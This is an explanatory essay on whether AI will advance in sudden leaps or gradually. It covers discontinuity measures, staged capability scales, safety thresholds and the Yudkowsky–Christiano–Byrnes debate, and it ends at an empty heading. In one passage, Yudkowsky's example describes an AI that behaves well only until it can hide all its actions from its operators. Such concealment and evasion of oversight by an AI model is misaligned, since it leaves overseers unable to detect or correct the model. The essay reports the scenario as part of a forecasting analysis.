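# Sudden leaps or gradual progress in AI, and what staged capability scales can show

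## What counts as a sudden leap, and what a staged scale is

Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it will progress gradually or in sudden leaps. Some expect each advance to follow a slightly smaller one, so that people who watch closely can see roughly what is coming. Others think a developer might skip stages that everyone expected, or announce a breakthrough that nobody outside the company had foreseen. The dispute is mostly about progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most cognitive tasks (definitions differ), and from there to superintelligence, which far exceeds them.

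Whether AI progress is sudden or gradual affects how much warning anyone would get. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an analysis by a group that researches the prospects of advanced AI, links a large leap to one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage over all others, or to a great deal depending on a single deployment.

Developers have published staged scales, which sort AI systems into a few ordered levels and describe each one. Such a scale suggests that progress will come one level at a time. When OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adopted such a scale, the journalist Sharon Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, doubted that the company would advance that way. She thought it just as possible that OpenAI would keep its progress quiet and then announce a "Eureka!" moment that took it past a level or two.

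### Measuring a leap in years

A leap is a departure from a trend, so measuring one requires knowing the trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation. It measures a discontinuity by how many years earlier than expected the progress arrived.

Suppose some measure of a technology stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years instead of 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In general, if the measure goes from *a* to *b* in *t* years, and *r* is the past yearly rate, the size of the discontinuity is (*b* − *a*)/*r* − *t*. If the old trend had continued, the measure would have reached 610 after five years, and the formula would give zero.

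AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it is worth 100 or more. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only when the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly lies outside any plausible continuation. In 2007 the ratings of the best chess programs jumped by what AI Impacts puts at a bit over five years of progress, too little to count even as moderate.

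The arithmetic is easy, and most of the judgement goes into choosing what to measure and which past progress to compare it with. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in the energy released per unit weight of explosive, but it is unclear whether they made explosives any more cost-effective. The curve fitted to past progress matters as much as the measure. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped by more than ten years' progress eleven times between 1637 and 1876 when compared with a straight line or an exponential. All of those jumps fall below ten years if the curve is a hyperbola, whose growth rate itself keeps rising.

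AI Impacts does not count the first appearance of something new as a discontinuity, because every metric that starts at zero would then have one. For example, the number of scooters of a certain brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production. Since the earlier rate was zero, that is infinitely many years of progress in a day. The first AGI would therefore be a discontinuity only if it were far above its predecessors on some measure that people were already improving.

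The size of a leap in years also depends on how fast the field was already moving. If the trend in the example had been rising by 20 units a year, the same step from 600 to 800 would have been 10 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 5 years. In a field as fast as AI, an advance that startles everyone may therefore be a discontinuity of only a year or two, and one of ten years would be enormous.

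### Continuity, speed and slope

Gradual progress here means progress in which each advance follows a slightly smaller one, and it can still be very fast. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. It does not assume that they will rise smoothly over time. If AI systems began to do AI research themselves, research effort could surge, and capability might then jump when plotted against time while still rising smoothly when plotted against effort. A claim that progress is continuous therefore needs to specify whether progress is measured against time or against inputs.

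A trend can also change slope without a jump. The imaginary technology from before rises by 2 units a year. If it makes a single jump worth 95 years of progress and then returns to its old rate, every later milestone arrives 95 years early. If its rate instead rises permanently from 2 units a year to 4, nothing looks unusual on the day of the change, but a milestone 100 units away arrives 25 years early, one 200 units away arrives 50 years early, and the gain keeps growing for more distant milestones.

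A sudden jump and faster growth sometimes happen together. In 1956 a British aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, beat the airspeed record by what AI Impacts counts as 19 years of progress, and from then on the record rose by about 129 miles per hour each year, up from 16. The land speed record's yearly growth also increased, from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour, around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, but measured against a single straight line through all the records, it never had a discontinuity of more than ten years of progress.

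In the best-known story about AI, AI systems improve AI systems, which then do the same in turn. AI Impacts points out that such a loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. But if the growth rate rose quickly enough, people living through it might not be able to distinguish it from a discontinuity.

Much of the older literature discusses these matters under the name of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers have used the word in different ways, which has caused a good deal of confusion. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* catalogues these uses, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which is based on duration. In his terms, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano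 instead calls a takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would be an upheaval by ordinary standards, and Bostrom might well call it moderate. Unlike Bostrom's definition, which is about speed, Christiano's is about whether a milder acceleration comes before a violent one. It also concerns AI's effect on the economy, which can differ a good deal from what AI is able to do.

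### Leaps to AGI and leaps from it

"Hard takeoff" is also ambiguous in another way. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates two claims that people often conflate. Sudden emergence is the claim that AI systems will remain mostly inconsequential until an extremely capable one abruptly appears. Explosive aftermath is the claim that capability will rise sharply once AGI exists. Issa Rice's wiki, in *Sudden emergence*, describes them as a discontinuity *to* AGI and a discontinuity *from* it, and notes that it is often unclear which one people mean by a hard takeoff.

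AGI's sudden arrival and its rapid improvement afterwards could each happen without the other. AGI might follow a long series of systems that were nearly as good and then improve itself very quickly, or it might arrive without any close predecessors and then improve at the ordinary pace.

In the 2020 interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, of the Future of Humanity Institute, called the sudden emergence scenario a "brain in a box". In this scenario, there are only narrow systems without much impact for some time. Then, over perhaps a day or a month, a single system appears that is about as capable as a person at almost everything. Garfinkel said that the classic writing on AI risk argues at length for the later intelligence explosion but often treats this sudden arrival almost as a background assumption.

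In one alternative, which he calls smooth expansion, AI systems take on more of the tasks that people can do each year, and individual systems become more general. One system would still be the first to do everything a person can, but by then it might already be far better than people at most tasks, and many other highly competent systems might also exist. People could do almost the same things with AI the day before AGI arrived as the day after.

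### Four things that can jump

A "leap in AI" can mean a jump in capability, effects, public knowledge or position on a scale, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A jump in capability is a sudden increase in what an AI system can do. It can be narrow, as when a model abruptly masters one kind of problem, or broad, as when it improves at all kinds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats narrow jumps as less alarming because the model's other weaknesses will probably keep it from accomplishing much in practice.

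A jump in effects is a sudden change in the world outside the laboratory, such as in output, employment, science or war. A jump in capability need not cause one. A model might be able to do a job for years while law, cost or habit keeps it out of the workplace. In medicine, penicillin did not produce a discontinuity of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis, according to AI Impacts. A jump in effects could also happen without a jump in capability, if a steep price cut brought last year's model into a million offices within a month.

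A jump in public knowledge happens when outsiders learn of something that a developer already had. In July 2024 OpenAI's leaders showed staff a research project, built on its GPT-4 model, that they thought displayed new skills approaching human reasoning. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* made this public by anonymously quoting a person who had no permission to talk to the press. If nobody had talked, the finished work might have taken the public by surprise months later.

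Last, a system can cross a line on a scale. A student whose mark rises from 69 to 70 may move up a whole grade, while one whose mark rises from 70 to 79 may stay in the same grade. How much we can learn from such a crossing depends on where the lines are and what lies between them.

### OpenAI's five levels and DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Executives and other senior leaders at OpenAI drew up the company's scale, and the company presented it to employees at an all-hands meeting in July 2024. Bloomberg reported it two days later. The short descriptions below come from the company document, as Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* relayed them:

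1. Chatbots: AI with conversational language
2. Reasoners: human-level problem-solving
3. Agents: systems that can take actions
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization

Bloomberg described the levels somewhat more fully. In its account, a reasoner does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools, and an agent can spend several days acting on a user's behalf. The two accounts differ slightly at level 4, where AI that "can aid in invention" is a lower bar than Bloomberg's AI that can come up with new innovations. OpenAI told its staff that it was at level 1 and "on the cusp" of level 2. It considered the levels unfinished and expected to adjust them. AGI, the company's stated goal, is not on the list, and Goldman asked whether it was supposed to arrive at level 4, level 5 or a future level 6.

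Google DeepMind's scale is older and more elaborate. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does compared with people who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with literate, fluent adults. Generality is the range of tasks it can do that well. A calculator and a chess program are narrow, while a chatbot is general.

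| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General systems, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing small tasks online, through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri | none |
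| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue at chess, AlphaGo at Go | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all people | AlphaFold at predicting protein structures | none |

A general system earns a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 the leading chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were weaker at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall. They didn't specify which tasks to include or what share of them would be enough, and they proposed no test. They warned that progress between levels might be nonlinear, and that a system that had learned how to learn new skills might advance faster.

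The paper rates what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, and puts autonomy on a separate six-level scale, from no AI to a fully independent AI agent. OpenAI's list is a single scale, on which the ability to act comes after the ability to reason. The paper's capability scale and OpenAI's list also place AGI differently. Morris and colleagues match many existing definitions of AGI to their Competent level, but they put OpenAI's definition (systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work) two levels higher, at Exceptional.

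A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes a finer measure. It would test systems on ten cognitive faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and report the percentage of a representative sample of adults that the system outperforms on each. The result would be a profile of strengths and weaknesses, whereas the earlier scale gave a single level.

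### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous abilities, also use levels, but for a different purpose. OpenAI's five levels and the Levels of AGI describe how far AI has come, while safety frameworks use capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger a safeguard or a decision once a model has them. The AI developer Anthropic published the first version of its framework in 2023 and modelled its levels on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. According to Morris and colleagues, each level pairs certain dangerous capabilities with the containment a model then needs.

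OpenAI made a similar proposal on 30 November 2026. In an essay that the Free Press Journal covered in *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company argued that developers should pass each successive capability threshold only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. It favours basing these thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which varies continuously and has no natural steps.

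Because the scales have different purposes, mistakes on them have different consequences. If a progress scale puts a model one level too low, readers get a wrong impression. If a company notices too late that its model has crossed a threshold, it may already be running a dangerous model without the protection it promised. A model can also become dangerous without rising on a general scale. Morris and colleagues themselves mention a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

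Each kind of jump should leave different evidence. After a leap in capability, one model would be far above the trend line through earlier models. A leap in effects would show up in figures for output or employment. A leap in public knowledge would look like a leap in capability to outsiders until they learned how long the developer had had the model. A staged scale can show any of these leaps only by a system moving to a new level. Would a system change level whenever AI had leapt, and only then?

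## The case for expecting sudden leaps

People who expect sudden leaps in AI reason mostly from what intelligence is and how someone might build it, and seldom from charts of recent models. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has argued since the 2000s that AI could go from unremarkable to overwhelming in a very short time. Nate Soares, the institute's president, largely agrees. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, has written the fullest recent defence of the view.

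*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a scenario that this camp used to discuss as "foom". A small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Byrnes knows that few people now believe this. He guesses that more than 95 percent of those who work on AI alignment, safety and governance think large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

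Yudkowsky bases much of his case for sudden leaps on AI systems that improve themselves. Other arguments for leaps would hold even if people did all the research.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees parted several million years ago, and the two species still share most of their DNA. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same general plan. Yet humans have landed on the Moon, and chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks. Yudkowsky concluded in 2008 that general intelligence may have a critical threshold, like "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". In steps, the argument goes:

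1. Only a small biological change separates humans from their nearest relatives.
2. That change made a vast difference to what they can do.
3. Building an AI system is enough like evolving a brain for the same to hold.
4. So somewhere near human level, a small improvement in design will vastly increase what an AI system can do.

Yudkowsky thought the history suggested this only "lightly". Soares draws on the same history to describe what he calls a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities begin to carry over to fields far from its training, so that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology at roughly the same time.

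The usual objection is that natural selection favoured apes that survived and got on with one another in the short run, not apes that did science. AI Impacts finds it quite unclear that humans were disproportionately better than earlier hominids by that standard. The leap may have been in abilities that evolution had not been selecting for, whereas AI developers aim directly at science, programming and business. If evolution had selected for these abilities, it might have produced an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was somewhat worse at them than people are.

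Byrnes points out that humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain that evolved on the African savannah, though none of these has a straightforward connection to life there. If selection for one set of tasks could produce a mind capable of all those others, developers who train a system on one set of tasks might be similarly surprised by what else it can do.

This shows that ability can be far more general than the training that produced it, but not that the generality comes in one small step. People had brains of roughly the modern size for well over a hundred thousand years before they took up farming, about 12,000 years ago. Their achievements then grew rapidly with hardly any change in biology, so much of that growth probably came from language and from passing on what others had learned. A defender can point out that AI would not have to wait for culture to build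 up, because people have already written it down. But LLMs have been training on those writings for years, and they have improved from one model to the next.

A variant of the argument rests on brain size alone. If size accounts for most of the difference between apes and people, more hardware should produce disproportionately better AI. AI Impacts replies that, if so, developers would have bought a great deal of hardware long before AI reached human level. It would be strange for them to leave such a cheap improvement to the end.

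If the argument is right, AI capability will jump across many fields after a modest change in design, and effects on the world will soon follow. Each useful system that performs between ape and human level on tasks developers care about is evidence against the argument. The argument would be stronger if individual people turned out to be radically better than apes at a specific mental task that evolution had plausibly favoured all along.

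### One missing idea

Yudkowsky's "last gear" also suggests an argument that does not rely on the comparison with chimpanzees. People discover simple things in a few steps. If a simple thing is also very valuable, some of those steps must bring large gains. General intelligence may be simple in this sense. If so, whoever finds the last insight would get most of the gain at once.

Byrnes's evidence for simplicity is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The instructions for building it must fit in the genome, which is rather small. Dozens of theories about how it works contradict one another, and Byrnes concludes that nobody yet understands this very powerful algorithm.

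The size of a leap depends largely on how the insights combine. Suppose general intelligence requires ten insights and researchers have nine. If each contributes an equal share, the tenth improves performance by about 11 percent. If each triples performance, the tenth triples it again. If nothing works until all ten are in place, the tenth raises performance from zero to its full level. A nuclear bomb is like this last case, because a chain reaction dies out unless there is enough fissile material. Each insight matters more when there are few to find, but the argument for sudden leaps is strongest if the insights are also nearly useless on their own.

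One objection to expecting a sudden leap is that the missing idea would make so much money that someone should have found it already. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano and concedes that such late, sudden breakthroughs are rare, but he offers a few examples: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a redesigned baseball bat and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose simple framework for reasoning about cause and effect cleared up decades of confusion. The bat and the suitcase are poor precedents for AGI, since nobody was spending fortunes on improving either.

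Byrnes's better example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stayed open despite a million-dollar prize. In 2025 he did not know whether its proof would be intricate or elegant. It was proved in November 2026, 167 years after Riemann posed it, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). So a problem can defeat clever, well-motivated people for generations and still have a solution within reach. But the example is awkward for Byrnes, who thinks LLMs lack the core of intelligence, because an LLM helped produce the proof.

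AI Impacts objects that society has invented many simple things, and large discontinuities have still been rare. Anyone who thinks intelligence is simpler than all those inventions needs a strong reason, and AI Impacts knows of none.

LLMs provide evidence for both sudden leaps and gradual progress. A fairly short recipe, training a large neural network to predict the next piece of text, has led to systems that converse, write software and prove theorems. That is roughly what one would expect if intelligence had a simple core. But in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern LLMs, and pointed out that getting from there to the present systems still took many years of research. If the recipe already contains the essential idea, the remaining work is mostly adding hardware and refining the details, which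 would normally give steady progress.

Finding a missing idea would produce a broad jump in capability. If its discoverer kept it secret at first, the public would also learn of the new capability suddenly. The argument would fail if AGI emerged from a long series of modest additions to LLMs, or if the missing idea worked poorly for years after its discovery.

### A new paradigm

Byrnes goes further and estimates how little work would be left once researchers had the right idea. His argument has four premises:

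1. LLMs will never do certain things that people can do, such as founding a company and building it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without help.
2. A different learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, could do them.
3. Most of the work lies in getting that algorithm to do anything impressive at all.
4. From that point, superintelligence needs little more research and little computing power.

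It follows that superintelligence would arrive soon after the new method first impressed anyone, and perhaps at the same moment.

Byrnes takes "little more research" to mean perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, in which the same advance takes millions of person-years. He estimates that it would take between zero and two calendar years, and at the low end a single training run would produce the entire advance. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train and run a human-level system. Training would then use a thousandth of the computing that developers used to train LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, so his guess implies roughly 2 × 10²².

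The third premise needs the most explaining. LLMs become impressive early because they imitate human writing, which gives them a large stock of existing knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. Byrnes compares it with children who grow up without a grammatical language and create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. He thinks a system that could reach human understanding this way could go further with little extra work. His example is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess by playing against itself. After the long work of getting it to the level of a skilled human, its developers needed to do very little more to get it far beyond that level.

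Byrnes borrows a formula from Nick Bostrom to explain how his view differs from other predictions of a fast takeoff:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. People who expect a fast takeoff from LLMs generally think recalcitrance is high and rising but effort will rise faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once the method changes, so ordinary effort would be enough for a fast takeoff and self-improvement would only make it faster.

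He also expects no useful early products, because the researchers would not need revenue to pay for giant data centres, and an engineer could achieve more by improving the model than by launching it. Superintelligence would therefore appear in a world much like today's, with better chips and more LLMs. He thinks the new paradigm is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, but admits that nobody knows.

Greenblatt's main objection is that a weaker version of the new method would come first. Researchers would combine it with LLMs and run it on enormous clusters before anyone made it efficient enough for a gaming card. He expects that more than a year before such a card could train a superintelligence, someone will have used a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He also sees no reason why developers couldn't add more imitation than the brain uses, which would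 make early versions useful sooner.

Byrnes answers that progress would be smooth only if some bottleneck let the new method do impressive work but kept it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He cannot see what that bottleneck would be. Greenblatt suggests inefficiency. An early system might need a thousand times the computing that a human brain does in a lifetime to match top experts, and researchers would need time to close that gap.

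Go can support the case for either sudden leaps or gradual progress. Greenblatt notes that in one training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best between its 15th and 40th hours. But Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, partly because programmers could build mediocre ones from human games and rules of thumb. He estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more computing.

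The history of LLMs offers some indirect evidence on how much a new method improves after it is adopted. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that after researchers adopted the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, refinements to the core learning algorithm made training less than ten times more efficient between 2018 and early 2026. He thinks common estimates of algorithmic progress, which would compound to a thousandfold or more over seven years, double-count gains or credit algorithms with gains that came from larger scale. If he is right, researchers got close to the limits of the method quickly, and might do so again with the next one. He does not consider the analogy strong evidence. His figure also leaves out better training data, which he considers important for LLMs but expects to matter little for a brain-like system.

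It is also unclear how much the new method would differ from existing ones. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* arranges AI's landmark discoveries as a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 to the transformer in 2017 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning. The more of these discoveries it uses, the more existing tools and expertise would carry over, and the harder it is to imagine the method staying obscure until it is nearly superhuman.

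Cheap computing makes Byrnes's scenario more plausible. In the discussion of *Foom and Doom 1*, one commenter estimated the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. A training run of that size cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later, when many small teams could afford to experiment. Another commenter was more skeptical because several rival designs had matched the transformer without substantially exceeding it, which suggests that they share a bottleneck. Someone else replied that the bottleneck might come from the approach all these designs share, in which case a different approach might avoid it.

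### Have language models hit a ceiling?

If LLMs reach superintelligence, Byrnes's new paradigm will come too late to matter. He wrote in 2025 that imitation naturally limits LLMs to existing human knowledge, and that it is unclear how to make them much better than that. Since then, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check and training reinforces the approaches that worked.

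Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, argues that LLMs' reliance on imitation has changed less than people think. He measures the contribution of each kind of learning in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance of success. In his made-up example, imitation lifts a model from practically no chance of doing a task to one in a thousand, and reinforcement learning takes it to 90 percent. Imitation supplies 322 bits and reinforcement learning only 10, though he admits that those last 10 make the difference between a useless model and a useful one.

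A critic replied that the size of the change is a poor guide to its importance, since a mathematical discovery often consists of a small new idea that rearranges familiar ones. Byrnes answered that mathematicians with the right background can quickly understand AI's results using concepts they already have. AlphaZero, by contrast, took 72 hours of training to rebuild centuries of knowledge about Go and chess from scratch and surpass it, and he saw nothing comparable from LLMs.

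This argument predates the Riemann proof. However much imitation contributed to that proof, it had eluded mathematicians since 1859 and lies outside existing human knowledge, so the proposed limit has not held in mathematics. Byrnes's claim about long, self-directed projects holds up better, since VentureBeat observes that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results.

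Progress of this kind weakens the argument for a new paradigm even if LLMs never reach AGI, because the better LLMs become, the more prepared the world will be when the new method arrives. LLMs might even help to invent it. Byrnes expects their help to be modest, but says the shift would be just as dangerous whoever made the discovery.

His argument implies a very large jump in capability, relative to either time or research effort. Public knowledge would jump too, because hardly anyone would have been paying attention. An LLM that built a billion-dollar company on its own would refute the first premise, and a brain-like system that did impressive work but then stayed at a middling level for five years would refute the fourth. But the view is hard to test before the new method exists, because someone who holds it expects to see nothing unusual until very late.

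### A faster method overtakes a slower one

There are usually several ways to do something, and some improve faster than others. If people start with a slow-improving method and a faster-improving one later overtakes it, progress speeds up when they switch. This overtaking argument doesn't depend on anyone having a single brilliant idea.

If the established method scores 600 and gains 2 points a year, while a new one scores 500 and gains 12, the gap closes by 10 points a year and the two meet after ten years, at 620. In general, if the old method starts at *a* and gains *r* a year, and the new one starts at *b* and gains *s*, they meet after (*a* − *b*)/(*s* − *r*) years. In this example, the best available score never jumps, but after the methods meet it rises six times as fast, so it pulls further ahead of the old trend every year.

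Defenders add that a new technology may improve faster once it overtakes the old one. Few people work on it while it is behind, so easy improvements go unmade until its success attracts more money and staff. Their favourite example is the shift from horses to cars. A maker of buggy whips around 1900 would have been badly wrong to forecast the future of transport from steady gains in horse breeding.

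Christiano accepts that new methods overtake old ones all the time, but replies that overall progress stays continuous when they do. Faster-improving methods usually start off worse, and there were plenty of bad cars before there were good ones. The level of performance would leap only if a new method were much better than the old one as soon as it worked at all, which is rare. His opponents answer that a few rare cases can matter more than all the others, and that no chart of horses' speeds could have revealed that someone was building an engine. They are right about the chart, but anyone who looked beyond it could have seen the early cars.

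AI has already been through one such change. Before the transformer, the leading language systems used LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer overtook them in 2017 and 2018. Its advantage grows with the size of the training run, so much of its benefit came gradually, as companies paid for bigger runs. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that such scale-dependent innovations account for most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency. Most of the other innovations the researchers tested had small effects, and together these improved efficiency less than tenfold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale-dependent innovations as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to future progress.

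More recently, a change of method also appears to have increased the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The next challengers to LLMs are not obscure. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes prominent researchers who have left leading AI companies to pursue alternatives such as world models, which learn how an environment behaves. Scaling up LLMs still works, and there is little hard evidence that it will soon stop. But if one of the alternatives overtakes LLMs, many investors will have been following it.

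So when a new method overtakes an old one, capability starts to grow faster but doesn't jump. The public may still be surprised if few people had followed the new method. Evidence that new methods keep merging into the existing trend without making it steeper would count against the argument.

### Uneven skills

A machine that takes over a job must be at least passable at every skill the job requires. By the time it learns the last one, it will probably be far better than people at some of the others. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which may be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough for every road. Cyclists' safety might therefore jump as the cars become common.

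A machine can't do a whole job until its weakest skill is good enough, so steady improvement in that skill can produce a sudden leap in what the machine can do. Suppose a competent person scores 100 in each skill, and a machine scores 300 for speed, 200 for knowledge and 60 for judgement. If its judgement improves by a steady 10 points a year, in four years it will be able to do the whole job, three times as fast as a person.

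However, a machine that cannot yet replace people can usually help them. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars will bring no leap in navigation. AI Impacts adds that one kind of process often replaces another, and if this regularly caused large discontinuities, history would contain more of them. But some of a machine's strengths are hard for people to use. For example, if a computer thinks very fast but cannot drive safely, a human driver has no way to benefit from its speed.

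Present AI is uneven. After the Riemann proof, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that lack of raw intelligence had not been the bottleneck in other fields. He thought the models had needed specialised knowledge, context and know-how, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. If Wang is right, supplying these could have large effects even if the models became no more intelligent. But know-how differs from field to field, so the gaps would probably close one at a time, producing many local jumps over years. Gaining a single general ability that models lack in every field, such as learning reliably on the job, could produce something closer to one big leap.

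This argument therefore gives more reason to expect jumps in effects than in capability. A staged scale could also show a jump, because fixing a single weakness that had kept a system at a low level might move it up several levels at once. A useful test is whether output rises sharply when AI takes over the last human step in a job. If it does, that step had been holding back the AI's other strengths. If output barely changes, people working with AI had already captured most of the benefit.

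## The case for expecting gradual progress

People who expect gradual progress usually start from how companies develop technology. Many firms compete to build useful AI, and each sells what it has instead of waiting for something perfect. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, gave the best-known version of this argument in 2018. He thinks gradual progress can still be fast, and in November 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

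### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano (2018) observes in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds the real one. He adds that the weaker system would also transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. The stronger system would arrive in a world that weaker systems had already changed.

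Competition gives companies a reason to build the intermediate systems. Suppose a system that could do all of an engineer's work would earn $100 billion a year, and one that could do most of it, with some human help, would earn $60 billion. The weaker system is easier to build, so some company will probably sell it first, and the last improvement will then be worth $40 billion a year. The same reasoning applies to still weaker systems, such as one that would earn $30 billion. Developers also have to trade off qualities such as speed and generality. Christiano agreed with a reader who inferred that the best available compromises will improve slowly and continuously, so no new system should suddenly beat all the others in every respect.

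This argument works only if the weaker version is easier to build and nearly as useful, and enough people are looking for it. It doesn't apply to Byrnes's scenario, in which a small group develops a method that everyone else ignores, because too few people are looking.

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. AI Impacts also quotes his prediction that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year doubling, which means that annual growth of 9 percent would come before 41 percent. He also expected AI that could produce 50 percent annual growth to come before AI that could produce 100 percent, probably years before. An economy growing by 50 percent a year would be more than seven times as large after five years.

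He describes a slow takeoff as faster progress, because AI would start to have large effects sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this is true only if one counts back from the arrival of superintelligence. People who expect a slow takeoff usually think superintelligence is further away, so counting forward from today, they expect the large effects later.

### When a near miss is worth nothing

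Yudkowsky accepts that a weaker version almost always comes first, but he denies that it has to matter. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the same pile was almost able to, but it was useless as a power source. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, but these were not aeroplanes that flew a fifth as fast. Yudkowsky also asks which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

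His most troubling example is an AI system that wants to act against its operators. If it can hide only 95 percent of what it does, it has good reason to behave, since the operators would catch it. Once it can hide everything, that reason disappears. A small gain in ability would completely change the system's behaviour, and its earlier good conduct would have given no warning.

These examples show that a near miss can be worthless, but in the market for AI it has usually had some value. Developers have sold one generation of language models after another, including many that soon looked poor. A programming assistant that fails at one task in five is still worth paying for, because a person can do the tasks it fails. In the discussion of *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, one participant thought it pretty clear that people and AI will produce more together than the two would separately,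 although full automation might also have large advantages. Christiano's argument is therefore strong where customers pay for partial success, but much weaker for abilities that are useful only when they work completely, such as escaping detection.

A reader suggested to Christiano that leaps might come from algorithms, since a single improvement can sometimes make typical problems a hundred times faster to solve. Christiano knew of no case that had mattered much to the economy. One such case would have made him somewhat more sympathetic to a fast takeoff, and if they were common, his view would probably have changed a lot. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

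### What Christiano expects now

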